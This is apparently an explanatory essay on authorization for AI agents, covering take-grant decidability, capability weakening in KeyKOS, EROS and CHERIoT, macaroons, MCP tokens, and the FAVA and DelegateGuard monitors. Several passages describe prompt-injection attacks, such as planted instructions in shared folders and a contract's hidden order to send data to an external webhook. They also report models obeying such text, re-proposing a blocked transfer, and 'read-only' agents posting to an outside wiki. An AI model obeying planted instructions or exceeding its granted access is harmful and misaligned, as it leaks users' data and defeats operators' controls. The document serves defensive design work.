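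Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues, UC Davis and Snyder.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything, and each checks at most one condition | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
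| Commands never create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Only the four take-grant rules | Yes, in linear time |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method for solving them can take exponential time. The single-operation case is too weak for most systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the 1976 proof for this case, which assumed that deletions could be ignored, but they repaired the proof, so the result stands.

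### Agents that make their own tools and sub-agents

A runtime that starts sub-agents uses the create operation. The take-grant model shows that creation alone does not make safety undecidable, because the rules for passing rights afterwards matter more. Suppose an operator adds a rule that a sub-agent gains write access once its tests have passed and its parent holds a release role. This rule is a command with two conditions, and there is no general safety test for a runtime that accepts any rule of this kind. Capping the number of sub-agents makes safety decidable again, although Harrison and colleagues warn that deciding it is still not easy.

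Agents that write and run their own programs add another kind of undecidability. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call an agent unsafe on an input if it ever asks to run a program that behaves like a dangerous one. One agent in their proof runs a harmless program on the user's input, then runs a dangerous program if the harmless one finishes. This agent is safe only if the harmless program never finishes, and for some programs no algorithm can determine this for every input. If context, values and running time are all limited, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. Franco and Gershenson also find that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe separately.

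Their result concerns which programs an agent runs, and a runtime can limit the agent's rights without knowing what those programs are. Suppose A writes a new tool, and the runtime runs it in an isolated process with only A's handles to N and Q. Even if nobody can predict what the tool will compute, it is one more subject in the take-grant graph, and the can-share test already accounts for its worst behaviour. The test depends on the isolation, because a tool that runs under a developer's account has ambient authority that no edge in the graph records.

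Harrison and colleagues noted that their theorem leaves room for proofs about particular systems and restricted classes, and take-grant is one such class. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, therefore goes too far when it likens predicting an agent's actions to the halting problem and concludes that nobody can quantify the agent's risk in advance.

The language operators use to write policies has similar limits. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that a runtime can enforce a policy call by call if the policy is written as a suitable automaton, which tracks the state of the run and recognises forbidden sequences. Analysing a policy before the run can be harder. If policies may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and compared with zero, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it would ever forbid anything. A smaller language avoids this problem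 and can still express rules such as requiring authentication before access, limiting messages to each recipient, and forbidding sending after a right has been withdrawn.

### How much cooperation to expect

Snyder says that can-share "presumes perfect cooperation" from all subjects. That was a very cautious assumption for the unrelated users of a time-sharing machine, so he also defined can-steal, which is true when p can obtain a right even though none of the original holders grants it to anyone. The main requirement is that p can gain t over one of those holders.

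With the improved queue and a folder that returns only data, A can obtain B's right to C through sharing but cannot steal it. Nobody holds t over B or N, and no rule can create such a right, so B has to put its own handle in the box. This is less reassuring if B is a language model than if B is a person guarding a file, because text in a ticket may persuade the model to give the handle away. Snyder's definition would count that as sharing. He allowed for an owner being tricked into helping with a theft, but only through steps other than granting the stolen right.

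Snyder also worked out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach its destination. In a UC Davis example with eight subjects, four must act before x can read z. An attacker would find it difficult to recruit four strangers, but agents may be easier to recruit together because they often read the same material. One passage planted in a shared folder could reach all four. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who plant instructions in web pages, documents, e-mails and agents' long-term memory.

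Suppose four agents each follow a planted instruction at a rate of 0.189, the mean for flagship models in Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark. If they fail independently, all four will follow it in about one attempt in 800 (0.189⁴ ≈ 0.0013). If they always fail together, all four will follow it in nearly one attempt in five. Agents that use the same model and similar prompts probably fail together more often than independent agents would. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* similarly points out that component diagrams exaggerate independence when several boxes share administration, updates or recovery.

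Even so, assuming full cooperation overstates what one planted passage can do. The passage has to reach every agent whose help the attacker needs, and each agent has to carry out its step in the right order. In the queue example, A must make the box and attach the right handle before B can put anything in the box.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) measures how many participants must act together to bring about an outcome in existing agent products. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the assistant alone could bring about 53% of the achievable outcomes in modes that require approval, and 100% with Full Access. In Google's Gemini, adding a second model as reviewer raised the number of participants who had to act together. This helps less if the reviewer reads the same hostile text as the agent it reviews. *AuthorityLens* notes that starting more agents can copy authority instead of dividing it.

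An analyst who applies can-share to agents must therefore decide which agents are reliable enough to delete from the graph. A fixed program that never grants handles is safe to delete. For the others, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes asking whether a limit still holds when the model is hijacked. By that standard, B stays in the graph unless the runtime itself stops B from granting its right to C. Many runtimes would not stop it. The paper found that three of four popular agent frameworks shipped no confinement and the fourth shipped only a partial form.

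### Checking a finite graph with FAVA

A runtime can record what has happened so far and check only the next action, so it doesn't have to predict every future graph. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such system, SEAgent, which adds a node to a graph for each tool call. In the paper's example, an agent that handles text messages forwards a request to an agent that manages settings. The settings agent tries to uninstall an app, and SEAgent blocks the call.

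Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, hand the check to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints or shows that there are none. FAVA works in these steps:

1. A language model turns the task description and other evidence into a structured record of what the agent may touch, do and send.
2. A fixed program converts the record into a graph of data sources, tool calls and destinations, with edges for data flow and required order.
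3. Labels such as "secret" spread along the edges, unless the data passes through a step that the operator trusts to remove them.
4. Before an action that has effects, the solver checks whether the action can have the capabilities it needs without breaking a rule.
5. A gateway blocks the action if the solver finds a violation, and also if the task still looks sensitive or ambiguous. The results of allowed actions go into the graph before the next check.

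For example, a rule against sending secrets over the network becomes the constraint

for every node v: ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

where H[v, secret] means that the label "secret" has reached v, and A[v, net:send] means that v has the capability to send. A rule that tests must pass before a commit becomes A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed, v).

An edge in a take-grant graph records a right that its holder may be able to pass on. Zhang and colleagues call FAVA's graph a permission graph, but most of its edges record where data came from and what had to happen first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping separate graphs for delegated rights and for the origins of content, and consulting both at each tool call.

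FAVA claims soundness only for a given finite graph and a fixed translation of the policy. Under those conditions, if the solver approves a set of capabilities, that set satisfies every rule in the translation. If a required capability would break a rule, the solver returns the path that causes the violation. The claim does not cover facts that the language model missed or data flows absent from the graph. It also assumes that every relevant action passes through the gateway, that the software behind the gateway never does more than the solver allowed, and that the policy translation and the trusted cleaning steps are correct.

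Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It stopped 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked, but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. On the two sets based on ordinary task descriptions, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, it allowed 3 of 72 harmless cases. Blocking every action would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, compared with FAVA's 90.8%, and the same 84.4% as FAVA on OpenAgentSafety. FAVA made no errors on the other two sets, but the larger of them supplied labelled evidence of the violations.

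The solver takes a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check on graphs of at most ten nodes. The 76 errors came mainly from building the graph. In one case, the language model treated an offensive remark quoted in an apology as new abuse, and FAVA blocked the message. In another, the model missed a repository's rules on tests and exports, so the solver had no constraint to apply and allowed the action.

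In the release example, a FAVA policy could label text from a customer's e-mail as untrusted and forbid it from reaching a write to C. The solver would find the path from the e-mail to C only if the graph included a link between A's write to the queue and B's read from it. FAVA's prototype runs a separate gateway for each instance. If A and B ran behind different gateways, someone would have to add that link. Otherwise the solver would correctly find no violation in B's graph, and B could write the customer's address into C.

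## Whether read-only access can become write access

In the take-grant graph, A could get write access to C through folder N only if A's edge to N carried take as well as read. Operators rarely see whether an edge carries both rights or only read, because file systems, databases and tool lists label both cases "read-only". If the runtime weakens every handle that A reads, A can't gain write access this way, however many handles it follows.

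Weakening affects only handles, so A might still make changes by using a password it reads, reopening a file by name, calling a "read" tool that changes something, or getting B to make the change. A team has to deal with each of these separately.

### Shallow and deep read-only

Shallow read-only access prevents a holder from changing an object, but the handles it reads out of that object keep their full rights. Deep read-only access also prevents the holder from changing anything it reaches through the object.

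In the release example, shallow read-only access to N stops A from adding, removing or replacing anything in the folder, but A can still get the handle to C from it and use that handle to write to C. Under deep read-only access, A gets a handle that lets it read C but not change it. That is still more than A had before, since its row in the access matrix gives it no right to C. If C contains passwords, the team would do better to let A read only the text in N, not the handles.

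A mailing list contributor suggested giving pages of capabilities the usual choice of read-write, read-only or no access. Jonathan Shapiro, who designed the capability operating system EROS, replied in *Re: Restricted storage* (2006) that "Read permission on capabilities implies transitive write permission". In his example, a process has a read-only capability to a page of capabilities, where slot 5 holds a read-write capability to a page of data. The process copies the capability out of slot 5, maps the data page into its own memory and writes to it. This doesn't break the read-only restriction, because the process hasn't altered the page of capabilities.

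Shallow read-only access can be useful. In a discussion of the Tahoe file system, Jed Donnelley described a project manager who gives colleagues a shallow read-only capability to a shared directory. Only the manager can change what the directory lists, but colleagues can write to any item for which the manager has included a write capability. Hardy (2008), in *Sharing Tahoe file system directories?*, replied that KeyKOS, a commercial capability system, had offered the same kind of access. Programmers seldom used it, but it was important for keeping programs isolated from one another. Programs from the same source shared a read-only list of approved capabilities, and write access to that list would have ended their isolation.

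### Boebert's argument

In 1984, W. E. Boebert used a shallow read-only grant to argue against capability systems in general. Miller and colleagues retell his argument in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The argument concerns a scheme for protecting secrets in which every program has a clearance and every resource has a classification. Under the Simple Security Property, a program may read only resources at or below its clearance. Under the \*-Property (read "star property"), it may write only to resources at or above its clearance. Together, the rules stop secrets from moving to lower levels.

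Boebert imagined one program with low clearance, another with high clearance, and two memory segments called Low and High. A trusted service hands out capabilities in accordance with the rules:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Low-clearance program | read, write | write |
| High-clearance program | read | read, write |

The attack then takes five steps:

1. The low-clearance program stores its write capability for Low inside Low.
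2. The high-clearance program reads Low and fetches the capability.
3. It reads a secret from High.
4. It uses the fetched capability to write the secret into Low.
5. The low-clearance program reads the secret.

The first two steps use only rights that the trusted service granted correctly, yet they give the high-clearance program a right that the service would have refused to grant.

The attack needs the high-clearance program to cooperate. The \*-Property exists for this situation, because a program may contain code hidden from its user. An agent may cooperate without hidden code if it follows an instruction it finds in Low.

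Boebert concluded that a machine can't enforce the \*-Property if capabilities are its only control on access to memory. Others took his argument to prove more, including Li Gong, who wrote in 1989 that Boebert had shown that such systems could not solve the confinement problem either.

### Keeping capabilities apart from data

Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's example works as he described it. They object to its assumption that a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data, because nearly all capability systems have separate operations for the two.

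With separate operations, the trusted service can distinguish four rights: reading data, writing data, fetching capabilities and storing capabilities. It grants the two data rights as before but grants the capability rights only within a level. The high-clearance program can still read every byte in Low, but it can't carry out step 2 because it has no right to fetch a capability from there.

No capability can now cross between the levels in either direction. Miller and colleagues cite a formal verification that a capability system with independent controls on data and on capabilities can enforce both the \*-Property and confinement. Boebert's conclusion does hold for a system that can't distinguish capabilities from data. Systems whose capabilities are strings of bits have this problem by default, although the designers of some found ways to avoid it.

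Another objection to this kind of impossibility proof, from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, is that it assumes a system controls access only by changing who holds which rights. A program placed between the high-clearance program and Low could also control access, for example by returning the bytes but withholding the capabilities.

An agent's folder tool can work the same way and return only text, but then the agent can no longer browse. If N contains a handle to a subfolder, A can't open the subfolder, so somebody has to grant access to each folder individually.

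### Weakening each handle on the way out

KeyKOS could let programs read without letting them write. It stored capabilities, which it called keys, separately from data. A page held 4,096 bytes of data, and a node had slots for sixteen keys. Programmers built larger structures as trees of nodes with pages at the ends.

A node key let its holder fetch keys from a node and store keys in it. A fetch key allowed only fetching, which sounds like read-only access. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, explains that it was too strong, because a program could use a fetch key on the top node to obtain a node key to a lower one, and then change the lower one. KeyKOS therefore added the sense key. It works like a fetch key, except that the kernel weakens every key before handing it over. Hardy gives the rule for each kind of key:

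| Key in the slot | What the holder of a sense key receives |
|---|---|
| Node key, fetch key or sense key | A sense key to the same node |
| Page key | A read-only key to the same page |
| Segment key (a range of memory) | A segment key that can't call the segment's keeper |
| A number, or a key to one of three harmless kernel services | The same key |
| Any other key | A null key, which gives no access to anything |

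A keeper is a program that the kernel calls when something goes wrong, such as an attempt to use an invalid memory address. The kernel gives the keeper a key that lets it change the segment. Without the restriction in the third row, a program with read access could deliberately cause a memory fault to trigger the keeper, which has write access.

The third row is incomplete because Hardy doesn't mention that the weakened segment key also refuses writes. It must refuse them if, as he concludes, a sense key "conveys no authority to influence a structure." *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, gives a stricter version, in which a segment key becomes a sense key like the keys in the first row.

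EROS has the same rule, called "weak". In *Re: instance and instantiator*, Shapiro (2005) describes it as a downgrade that the system applies to each capability as a program fetches it, making the result both read-only and weak. In EROS and its successor Coyotos, weakness is a permission setting that applies only to capabilities. In a follow-up to his 2006 message, Shapiro lists read, write and execute as the permissions for data, and read, write and weak as those for capabilities.

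Some capabilities have no read-only form. An endpoint capability lets its holder send messages to another program, and that program's code determines what the messages do. Marcus Brinkmann asked what would happen if someone introduced a new kind of object whose "read-only" capability supported operations that write. Shapiro answered that the weak rule turns every endpoint capability into a void one. The rule applies to all of them because the kernel can't determine whether the program at the other end only reads.

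That caution is a drawback for agents because many of the resources they use are services. Suppose N also stores a handle to a search service that changes nothing. Under the EROS rule, A would receive a void handle and could not search. The team could give A a separate handle to the service, but someone would first have to establish that searching is harmless.

An agent runtime can apply the rule in its own handle table, where each entry lists its rights and records whether it is "weak". When A uses a weak entry to read N and finds a handle there, the runtime adds that handle to A's table as a weak entry without the right to write. If the handle leads to a service or to anything else the runtime can't classify, the runtime adds no entry.

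### Why no write right is reachable

Folders can contain handles to other folders, to any depth and sometimes in loops. Induction on the number of fetches shows that the rule covers all of them.

Call a handle safe if it meets two conditions:

- It gives its holder no right to change anything or to send a message to another program.
- If its holder can fetch other handles through it, the system weakens each of them first.

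If w is the weakening rule with the stricter treatment of segment keys, every result in the table is safe. A sense key can't store anything, and it weakens whatever its holder fetches with it. A read-only page contains no keys. Numbers, null keys and the three kernel services can't change anything and don't lead to stored keys.

Suppose A starts with a weak handle h₀ to folder N, uses it to fetch handle h₁, uses h₁ to fetch h₂, and so on.

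- *No fetches.* h₀ is safe because the operator granted A a weak handle.
- *One more fetch.* Assume that hₙ is safe. If A finds a handle k through hₙ, the system returns hₙ₊₁ = w(k), which is safe because every result of w is safe.

So every handle on the path is safe. A can reach a handle only through a finite number of fetches, so it never gains write access by reading.

Loops make no difference, because the argument depends on the number of fetches, not the number of folders. Nor does it matter if B puts a new read-write handle into N while A is browsing, because the system weakens each handle when A fetches it. Shapiro notes that a system without the rule could still confine programs, but it would have to copy the whole structure in advance.

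The runtime must both remove the write right from each handle it returns and mark that handle as weak. Suppose it removes the write right but does not mark the handle as weak. If N holds a handle to subfolder M, and M holds a read-write handle to C, A first receives a read-only handle to M. Because this handle is not weak, A's next read returns the handle to C with its write right intact. A test in which N holds the handle to C directly would not reveal the mistake.

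The proof covers only the handles that A obtains through h₀. Boebert's two segments show how a program can obtain write access another way. Suppose the trusted service gives the high-clearance program a weak capability to Low, so that the program can no longer fetch a write capability from Low. The low-clearance program may still write to High, and if that right includes storing capabilities, it can store its write capability for Low there. The high-clearance program has full access to High, so it can fetch that capability with its write access intact. To prevent this, the service also has to stop the low-clearance program from storing capabilities in High, as Miller and colleagues' solution does.

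Something similar could happen in the release example. If A has full access to a scratch folder where B can store handles, a weak handle to N doesn't stop B from leaving a read-write handle to C in that folder.

### The same rule in hardware

CHERI is a family of processor designs that treat pointers as capabilities. Each pointer carries bounds and permissions, and the processor checks them whenever a program uses the pointer. *CHERIoT Architecture specification* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design to small internet-connected devices.

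CHERIoT's load-mutable permission corresponds to the absence of EROS's weak mark. When a program loads an ordinary pointer through one that lacks load-mutable, the processor removes the right to store from the loaded pointer. It also removes load-mutable, so the same restriction applies to every ordinary pointer reached through the loaded one.

*CHERIoT Audit* (Chisnall, 2025) shows how a developer can inspect these permissions before a device ships. The linker, which assembles the finished program, produces a report on the memory each component can use. The report lists load-mutable and store as separate permissions. In one entry, a component can load and store data in a 4,096-byte region that controls a device, but it can't load or store capabilities there.

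These reports make shallow read-only access easy to find. A component has this kind of access to a region if it can load capabilities from the region and has the load-mutable permission, but lacks permission to store. A team could search for every such case with Chisnall's audit tool, which runs queries over the reports.

The hardware protects pointers in the memory of one machine. The processor treats a handle to another company's ticket queue as ordinary data, so the agent's runtime has to reduce the handle's permissions.

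### Passwords and tokens in readable text

A weakening rule leaves bytes unchanged. If N contains a write token for C as text, A can read the token through a weak handle and use it to write to C, as long as A can send requests to the service that holds C.

In KeyKOS, programs referred to keys only by slot number, so no string they read from a page could act as a key. But a page could still contain a password for an outside service, and the kernel would have no way to recognise it.

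An agent that can only read logs could gain write access if the logs contain a copied token that grants it. Model Context Protocol servers now issue handles that carry the same risk if a server accepts them from anyone, because the handles may appear in logs and transcripts of tool calls.

The protocol's July 2026 revision also requires the result of reading a resource to include a field specifying whether shared caches may store a copy. If N contains a token and its server marks the folder as "public", a cache might pass the token to a reader that never contacted the server.

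The team can keep the token in the runtime's handle table, so A never sees its text. The service can also check who presents the token, so a copy is useless to anyone else. Searching N for strings that look like tokens is a weaker defence, because it finds familiar formats but may miss a password in the middle of a sentence.

### Names opened a second time

Suppose A's runtime opens a configuration file as read-only and gives A the handle. A can't write through this handle. But if A also has a shell with the ambient authority of a developer's account, it can reopen the file by its path and request write access. This bypasses the read-only handle, which still works as intended.

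A can do the same with a path it finds in the text of N. Making N deep read-only does not prevent this, because A's write access comes from the account, not the folder.

Tool servers can open resources that an agent names. Roots, a feature of the Model Context Protocol, let a client tell a server which directories to work in. The protocol's July 2026 revision deprecates Roots and suggests passing directories or files through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. If the model fills in the path as a tool parameter, the server opens the path the model chose, using the server's own rights. The model has less choice if the server takes its directories from its configuration and refuses paths outside them.

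To close this route, the team has to take away the account's rights. It can run A's shell in a separate environment where C doesn't exist or where the account can only read C. If any tool still runs under the developer's account and accepts any path, A can use that tool to reach C.

### Reads that have effects

The weak rule works for pages and nodes because the kernel defines what reading them means, but the owner of a web service or tool chooses which of its operations to call "read".

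The HTTP standard, which governs requests on the web, calls a method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is the best-known safe method. The definition allows side effects that the client didn't request, such as a log entry or a charge to an advertiser's account.

A website's owner can also use GET, the HTTP method meant for reading, to change data. Some websites put an action such as "delete" in the address of a page, so that fetching the address deletes the item. The HTTP standard tells owners to disable such actions for GET and other "safe" methods, but a client can't tell from the method whether they have. In 2026, AI agents whose web access was supposed to be read-only posted to an outside wiki.

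Tools for agents carry labels too. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no annotations that a server can attach to a tool, and the July revision lists no changes to them. One, `readOnlyHint`, indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. The default is "false", so a client should assume an unlabelled tool can make changes. A client might let a model call a tool labelled read-only without asking the user to confirm.

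All four annotations are hints, and clients must not trust them unless they trust the server that sent them. The post warns that a server can label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. When the designers discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification left each client to decide how much to rely on the annotations. Model Context Protocol's reference page *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations* is stricter, and says clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

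Even when it is accurate, `readOnlyHint` describes only what a tool does to its environment when the model calls it, not the rights of any handles in the result. A tool that reads N and returns C's write token is correctly labeled read-only, because it changes nothing. In the terms used for folders, the hint indicates at most shallow read-only access.

The post recommends using annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, and as one of several inputs to a policy engine. A team that needs a guarantee should use the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, the service that holds C could issue a credential that permits only reads. The service would then refuse a write even if the tool's label were misleading. The team still has to trust the service's definition of a read, which may include operations with effects that its programmers overlooked.

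### Requests to a deputy

Even if A has only a weak handle to N, it can use a ticket to get B to change C. B is then a confused deputy, because A has tricked it into misusing its own access. The weakening rule doesn't prevent this because it applies only to what A reads.

EROS and KeyKOS do block one version of this route. If N contained a handle for sending messages to B, the weakening rule would turn it into a void or null handle, so A couldn't use its read access to N to contact B. But the rule doesn't affect A's right to write to Q, which comes from a separate grant.

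Removing A's right to write to Q might not stop A from influencing C, because an agent that can only read still produces text for somebody. If the team pastes A's summaries into tickets, or if B reads them directly, A can influence C without write access to any resource. The label "read-only agent" correctly describes A's permissions but little of its authority, which includes this indirect influence.

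B should therefore provide the defence, for example by requiring a handle with each request or by checking the new value. Neither defence depends on whether A's access to N is shallow or deep.

| Route from reading to writing | What blocks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| N returns a handle to C with full rights | Return only text, or weaken every fetched handle and mark it weak | With weakening, A can still read C and whatever C leads to; handles to services stop working |
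| Another program stores a full-strength handle where A has full access | Stop that program from storing handles there | Any other place where both programs can exchange handles |
| N contains a password or token as text | Keep it in the runtime, and have the service check who presents it | Copies in logs, transcripts and caches; passwords that a search misses |
| A reopens a file by name | Run A and its tools without the account's rights to C | Any tool that accepts a path and runs under a more powerful account |
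| A "read" operation makes a change | A credential with which the service accepts only reads | Side effects in the service's own code |
| B makes the change for A | Require a handle with the request, or check the new value | Harmful changes that pass the check |

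## Passing on a handle with fewer rights

KeyKOS and EROS weaken every handle in the same fixed way, regardless of the new holder's task. An agent that delegates work to another agent usually needs a more specific limit. In the release example, B may need to let a sub-agent change only the timeout in configuration C, and only for the next ten minutes. Attenuation means deriving such a handle, with fewer rights, from one already held.

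### When one grant is narrower than another

We can treat a grant as the set of requests it permits, where each request includes an operation, a resource, argument values and a time. Grant G′ attenuates grant G, written G′ ⊑ G, if G permits every request that G′ permits. For example, B's right to write C and the sub-agent's narrower grant both permit the request "set C's timeout to 30 at 14:05", but only B's right permits "empty C".

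The relation is transitive, so if G₂ ⊑ G₁ and G₁ ⊑ G₀, then G₂ ⊑ G₀. If a system allows a delegation only when the new grant attenuates the old one, the last grant in a chain of any length permits nothing that the first didn't. The system only has to check each step and doesn't need to compare the last grant with the first.

Real systems compare grants field by field instead of listing every request they allow. They compare sets, such as the permitted operations, by inclusion, and limits, such as the expiry time, by size. Some grants aren't comparable because each allows something the other doesn't. For example, a holder of "read and write until 18:00" may pass on "read until 18:00", but not "read until 19:00", which has fewer operations but a later expiry.

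The guarantee applies to each chain of grants separately, so it doesn't limit what an agent can do by combining permissions from several chains. If a sub-agent gets read access to passwords from one parent and permission to post to a website from another, it can publish the passwords, even though neither chain added permissions. The order also includes equality (G ⊑ G), so the rule allows a parent to pass on everything it holds.

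### A wrapper object

In an object-capability language, B can attenuate its handle by writing a small object that holds the handle and offers fewer methods. In outline:

```
function timeoutSetter(config, clock, deadline):
    return function(seconds):
        if clock.now() < deadline and 1 <= seconds <= 60:
            config.write("timeout", seconds)
```

B passes the inner function to the sub-agent and keeps `config`. The sub-agent can call the function but can't access the variable inside it. It can wrap the function again, for example to allow only values below 30, and a call through the new wrapper then has to pass both tests.

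A wrapper can enforce any condition a programmer can write, without special support from the configuration service. But it has to keep running for as long as anyone uses it. It also has to wrap any handles it returns, for the same reason that a weak handle has to return weak handles. The wrapper relies on the language to keep its variables private, which ordinary Python doesn't do, because code that holds a function can inspect the variables the function captured. If the sub-agent runs its own Python, the wrapper belongs in a separate process or behind an entry in the runtime's handle table.

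### Macaroons and their chained hashes

A macaroon is a bearer token whose rights its holder can narrow without asking the service that issued it. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. Macaroons use a keyed hash, H(key, message), which turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key or work back from the string to the key.

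Here is how B could add two conditions to its right to write C:

1. The service that holds C keeps a secret key K. It chooses an identifier n for B's grant, computes s₀ = H(K, n) and gives B the macaroon (n; s₀).
2. B adds the condition c₁, "setting = timeout", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).
3. B adds the condition c₂, "time before 14:15", and computes s₂ = H(s₁, c₂).
4. B sends the sub-agent (n; c₁, c₂; s₂) and keeps s₀ and s₁ to itself.

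When the sub-agent presents this macaroon, the service uses n to find K and recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂. If its s₂ matches the one presented, it checks the request against both conditions.

To remove c₂, the sub-agent would have to present s₁, which it doesn't have and can't derive from s₂. To remove c₁ but keep c₂, it would need H(s₀, c₂), which it can't compute without s₀. It can add a third condition, because it holds s₂ and can compute s₃ = H(s₂, c₃). Adding "time before 18:00" wouldn't extend its access, because the service requires every condition to hold and the 14:15 limit still applies.

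The sub-agent's macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who finds a copy in a log can use it until 14:15, unless a further condition ties it to one holder. B's runtime should do the hashing and keep the wider macaroon, (n; s₀), out of the model's text, because a planted instruction may lead the model to send that one instead. The service also has to understand each condition and reject any macaroon with a condition it doesn't recognise.

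### Exchanging a token at its issuer

OAuth is the common standard by which services issue access tokens to programs. Its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, lets a program send the issuer one token and receive a different one. In ExMCP, a software library for MCP, such a request includes the issuer's address, the token to exchange and that token's type. It can also include the type of token wanted, the service that should accept it (the audience) and the scope, which is a named right such as "files:read".

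B could exchange its token for one that only the configuration service accepts, with a scope covering only timeouts. This works only if the issuer has defined such a scope. With a macaroon, B itself could add a condition limiting access to timeouts, as long as the service could check that condition.

The issuer creates the new token, so it can record who delegated to whom, tie the token to the receiving agent and refuse the exchange if circumstances have changed. It also decides how much the new token permits, so *Delegation Without Trust* rates token exchange as only partly ensuring that rights narrow, while macaroons ensure it directly. An issuer that approves any scope the user could have had might give the sub-agent more rights than B held.

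### What the Model Context Protocol supports between agents

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, doesn't provide for any of these three methods between agents. Its list of standards includes neither token exchange nor macaroons. Its roles are a client, a server and an authorization server, and none of these is for a second agent that receives part of the first agent's rights. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, still described the July revision as current in September.

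The text does limit where a token works. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This stops a malicious ticket server from reusing A's token at the configuration server. These rules don't help A give B fewer rights than A has, because a copy of A's bearer token would let B do everything A can do on that server. If B instead asks the authorization server for its own token, B gets a new grant that nobody has compared with A's.

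When a client needs another right, the server names the missing scope, and the client requests a broader token that covers it and all the scopes requested before. For example, a client that began with "files:read" and later needs to write one file asks for "files:read files:write". Repeating the earlier scopes is meant to keep the client from losing rights that other operations need. The authorization server can still refuse the request, but if it agrees, any sub-agent that shares the client's token also gains the write scope.

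According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an optional MCP extension for companies uses token exchange so that users don't have to approve each connection in a browser. The client gets a grant from the company's identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. This carries a user's identity to a client but doesn't derive B's rights from A's.

Developers can still build a wrapper as an MCP server that offers a few tools and calls a more powerful server. The protocol forbids the wrapper from forwarding its caller's token, so the wrapper needs its own token for the second server. This makes it a deputy, so it has to check each request as carefully as B should check tickets.

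### The grants in DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built attenuation into a reference monitor, a program outside the model that every action has to pass through. The monitor keeps a table of capabilities. Each has a grant

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

and, unless it came directly from the user's task, a link to the parent capability from which somebody derived it. In their main example, a user asks an orchestrating agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a second agent.

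| Field | Orchestrator's grant | Formatter's grant |
|---|---|---|
| h, holder | orchestrator | formatter |
| p, purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format |
| L, labels of data it may carry | contract.confidential | contract.confidential |
| O, operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| S, sinks (places it may send data) | user.response, internal | user.response |
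| d, remaining delegation depth | d | any number below d |
| r, revocation bit | not revoked | not revoked |

The monitor creates a child grant G_c from a parent grant G_p only if all of these hold:

- purpose(G_c) equals purpose(G_p) or lies beneath it, as "contract.summarize/format" lies beneath "contract.summarize".
- labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p).
- operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p).
- sinks(G_c) ⊆ sinks(G_p).
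- depth(G_c) < depth(G_p).

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. The depth falls at each step, so a chain can't continue forever, though one parent can have many children.

When an agent proposes to move data, the monitor checks that the agent holds the capability it presents, that the purpose, operation, labels and sink all fall within the grant, and that nobody has revoked the capability or any of its ancestors.

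Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send all restrictive covenants to "external.webhook" before formatting, and the formatter's model follows it by proposing the transfer. The monitor blocks the transfer because the formatter's only sink is "user.response". If the formatter had the right to delegate and tried to create a helper with the webhook among its sinks, the monitor would block that grant too. The formatter can still return the finished summary to the user.

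### What DelegateGuard stopped

The benchmark has five office workflows: sorting e-mail, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing notes on customers. Each has one legitimate sink. The attacker uses a tool's output, shared memory or another agent's message to deliver hostile text to the agent. The text is meant to make the agent send data outside, create a more powerful delegate, or act after the user has cancelled the task. Combining the five workflows, three delivery routes and three goals gives 45 attacked cases, each paired with a harmless one.

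DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless transfers in a test with scripted proposals. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this result only as a check that the code follows the rules, since every attack involves a request for something outside the grant.

Two open models then read the hostile text. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. The monitor blocked every one of these proposals. Both models are small, so the two counts are weak evidence of how often a current flagship model would obey. The blocking doesn't depend on the model, provided that every action goes through the monitor.

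A third study ran Qwen2.5-7B through 90 conversations, half of them attacked, in which agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. The model proposed 102 unsafe actions. Without a monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked conversations leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did, and all 45 harmless conversations finished. In one e-mail case, the model proposed the webhook again after receiving the monitor's refusal.

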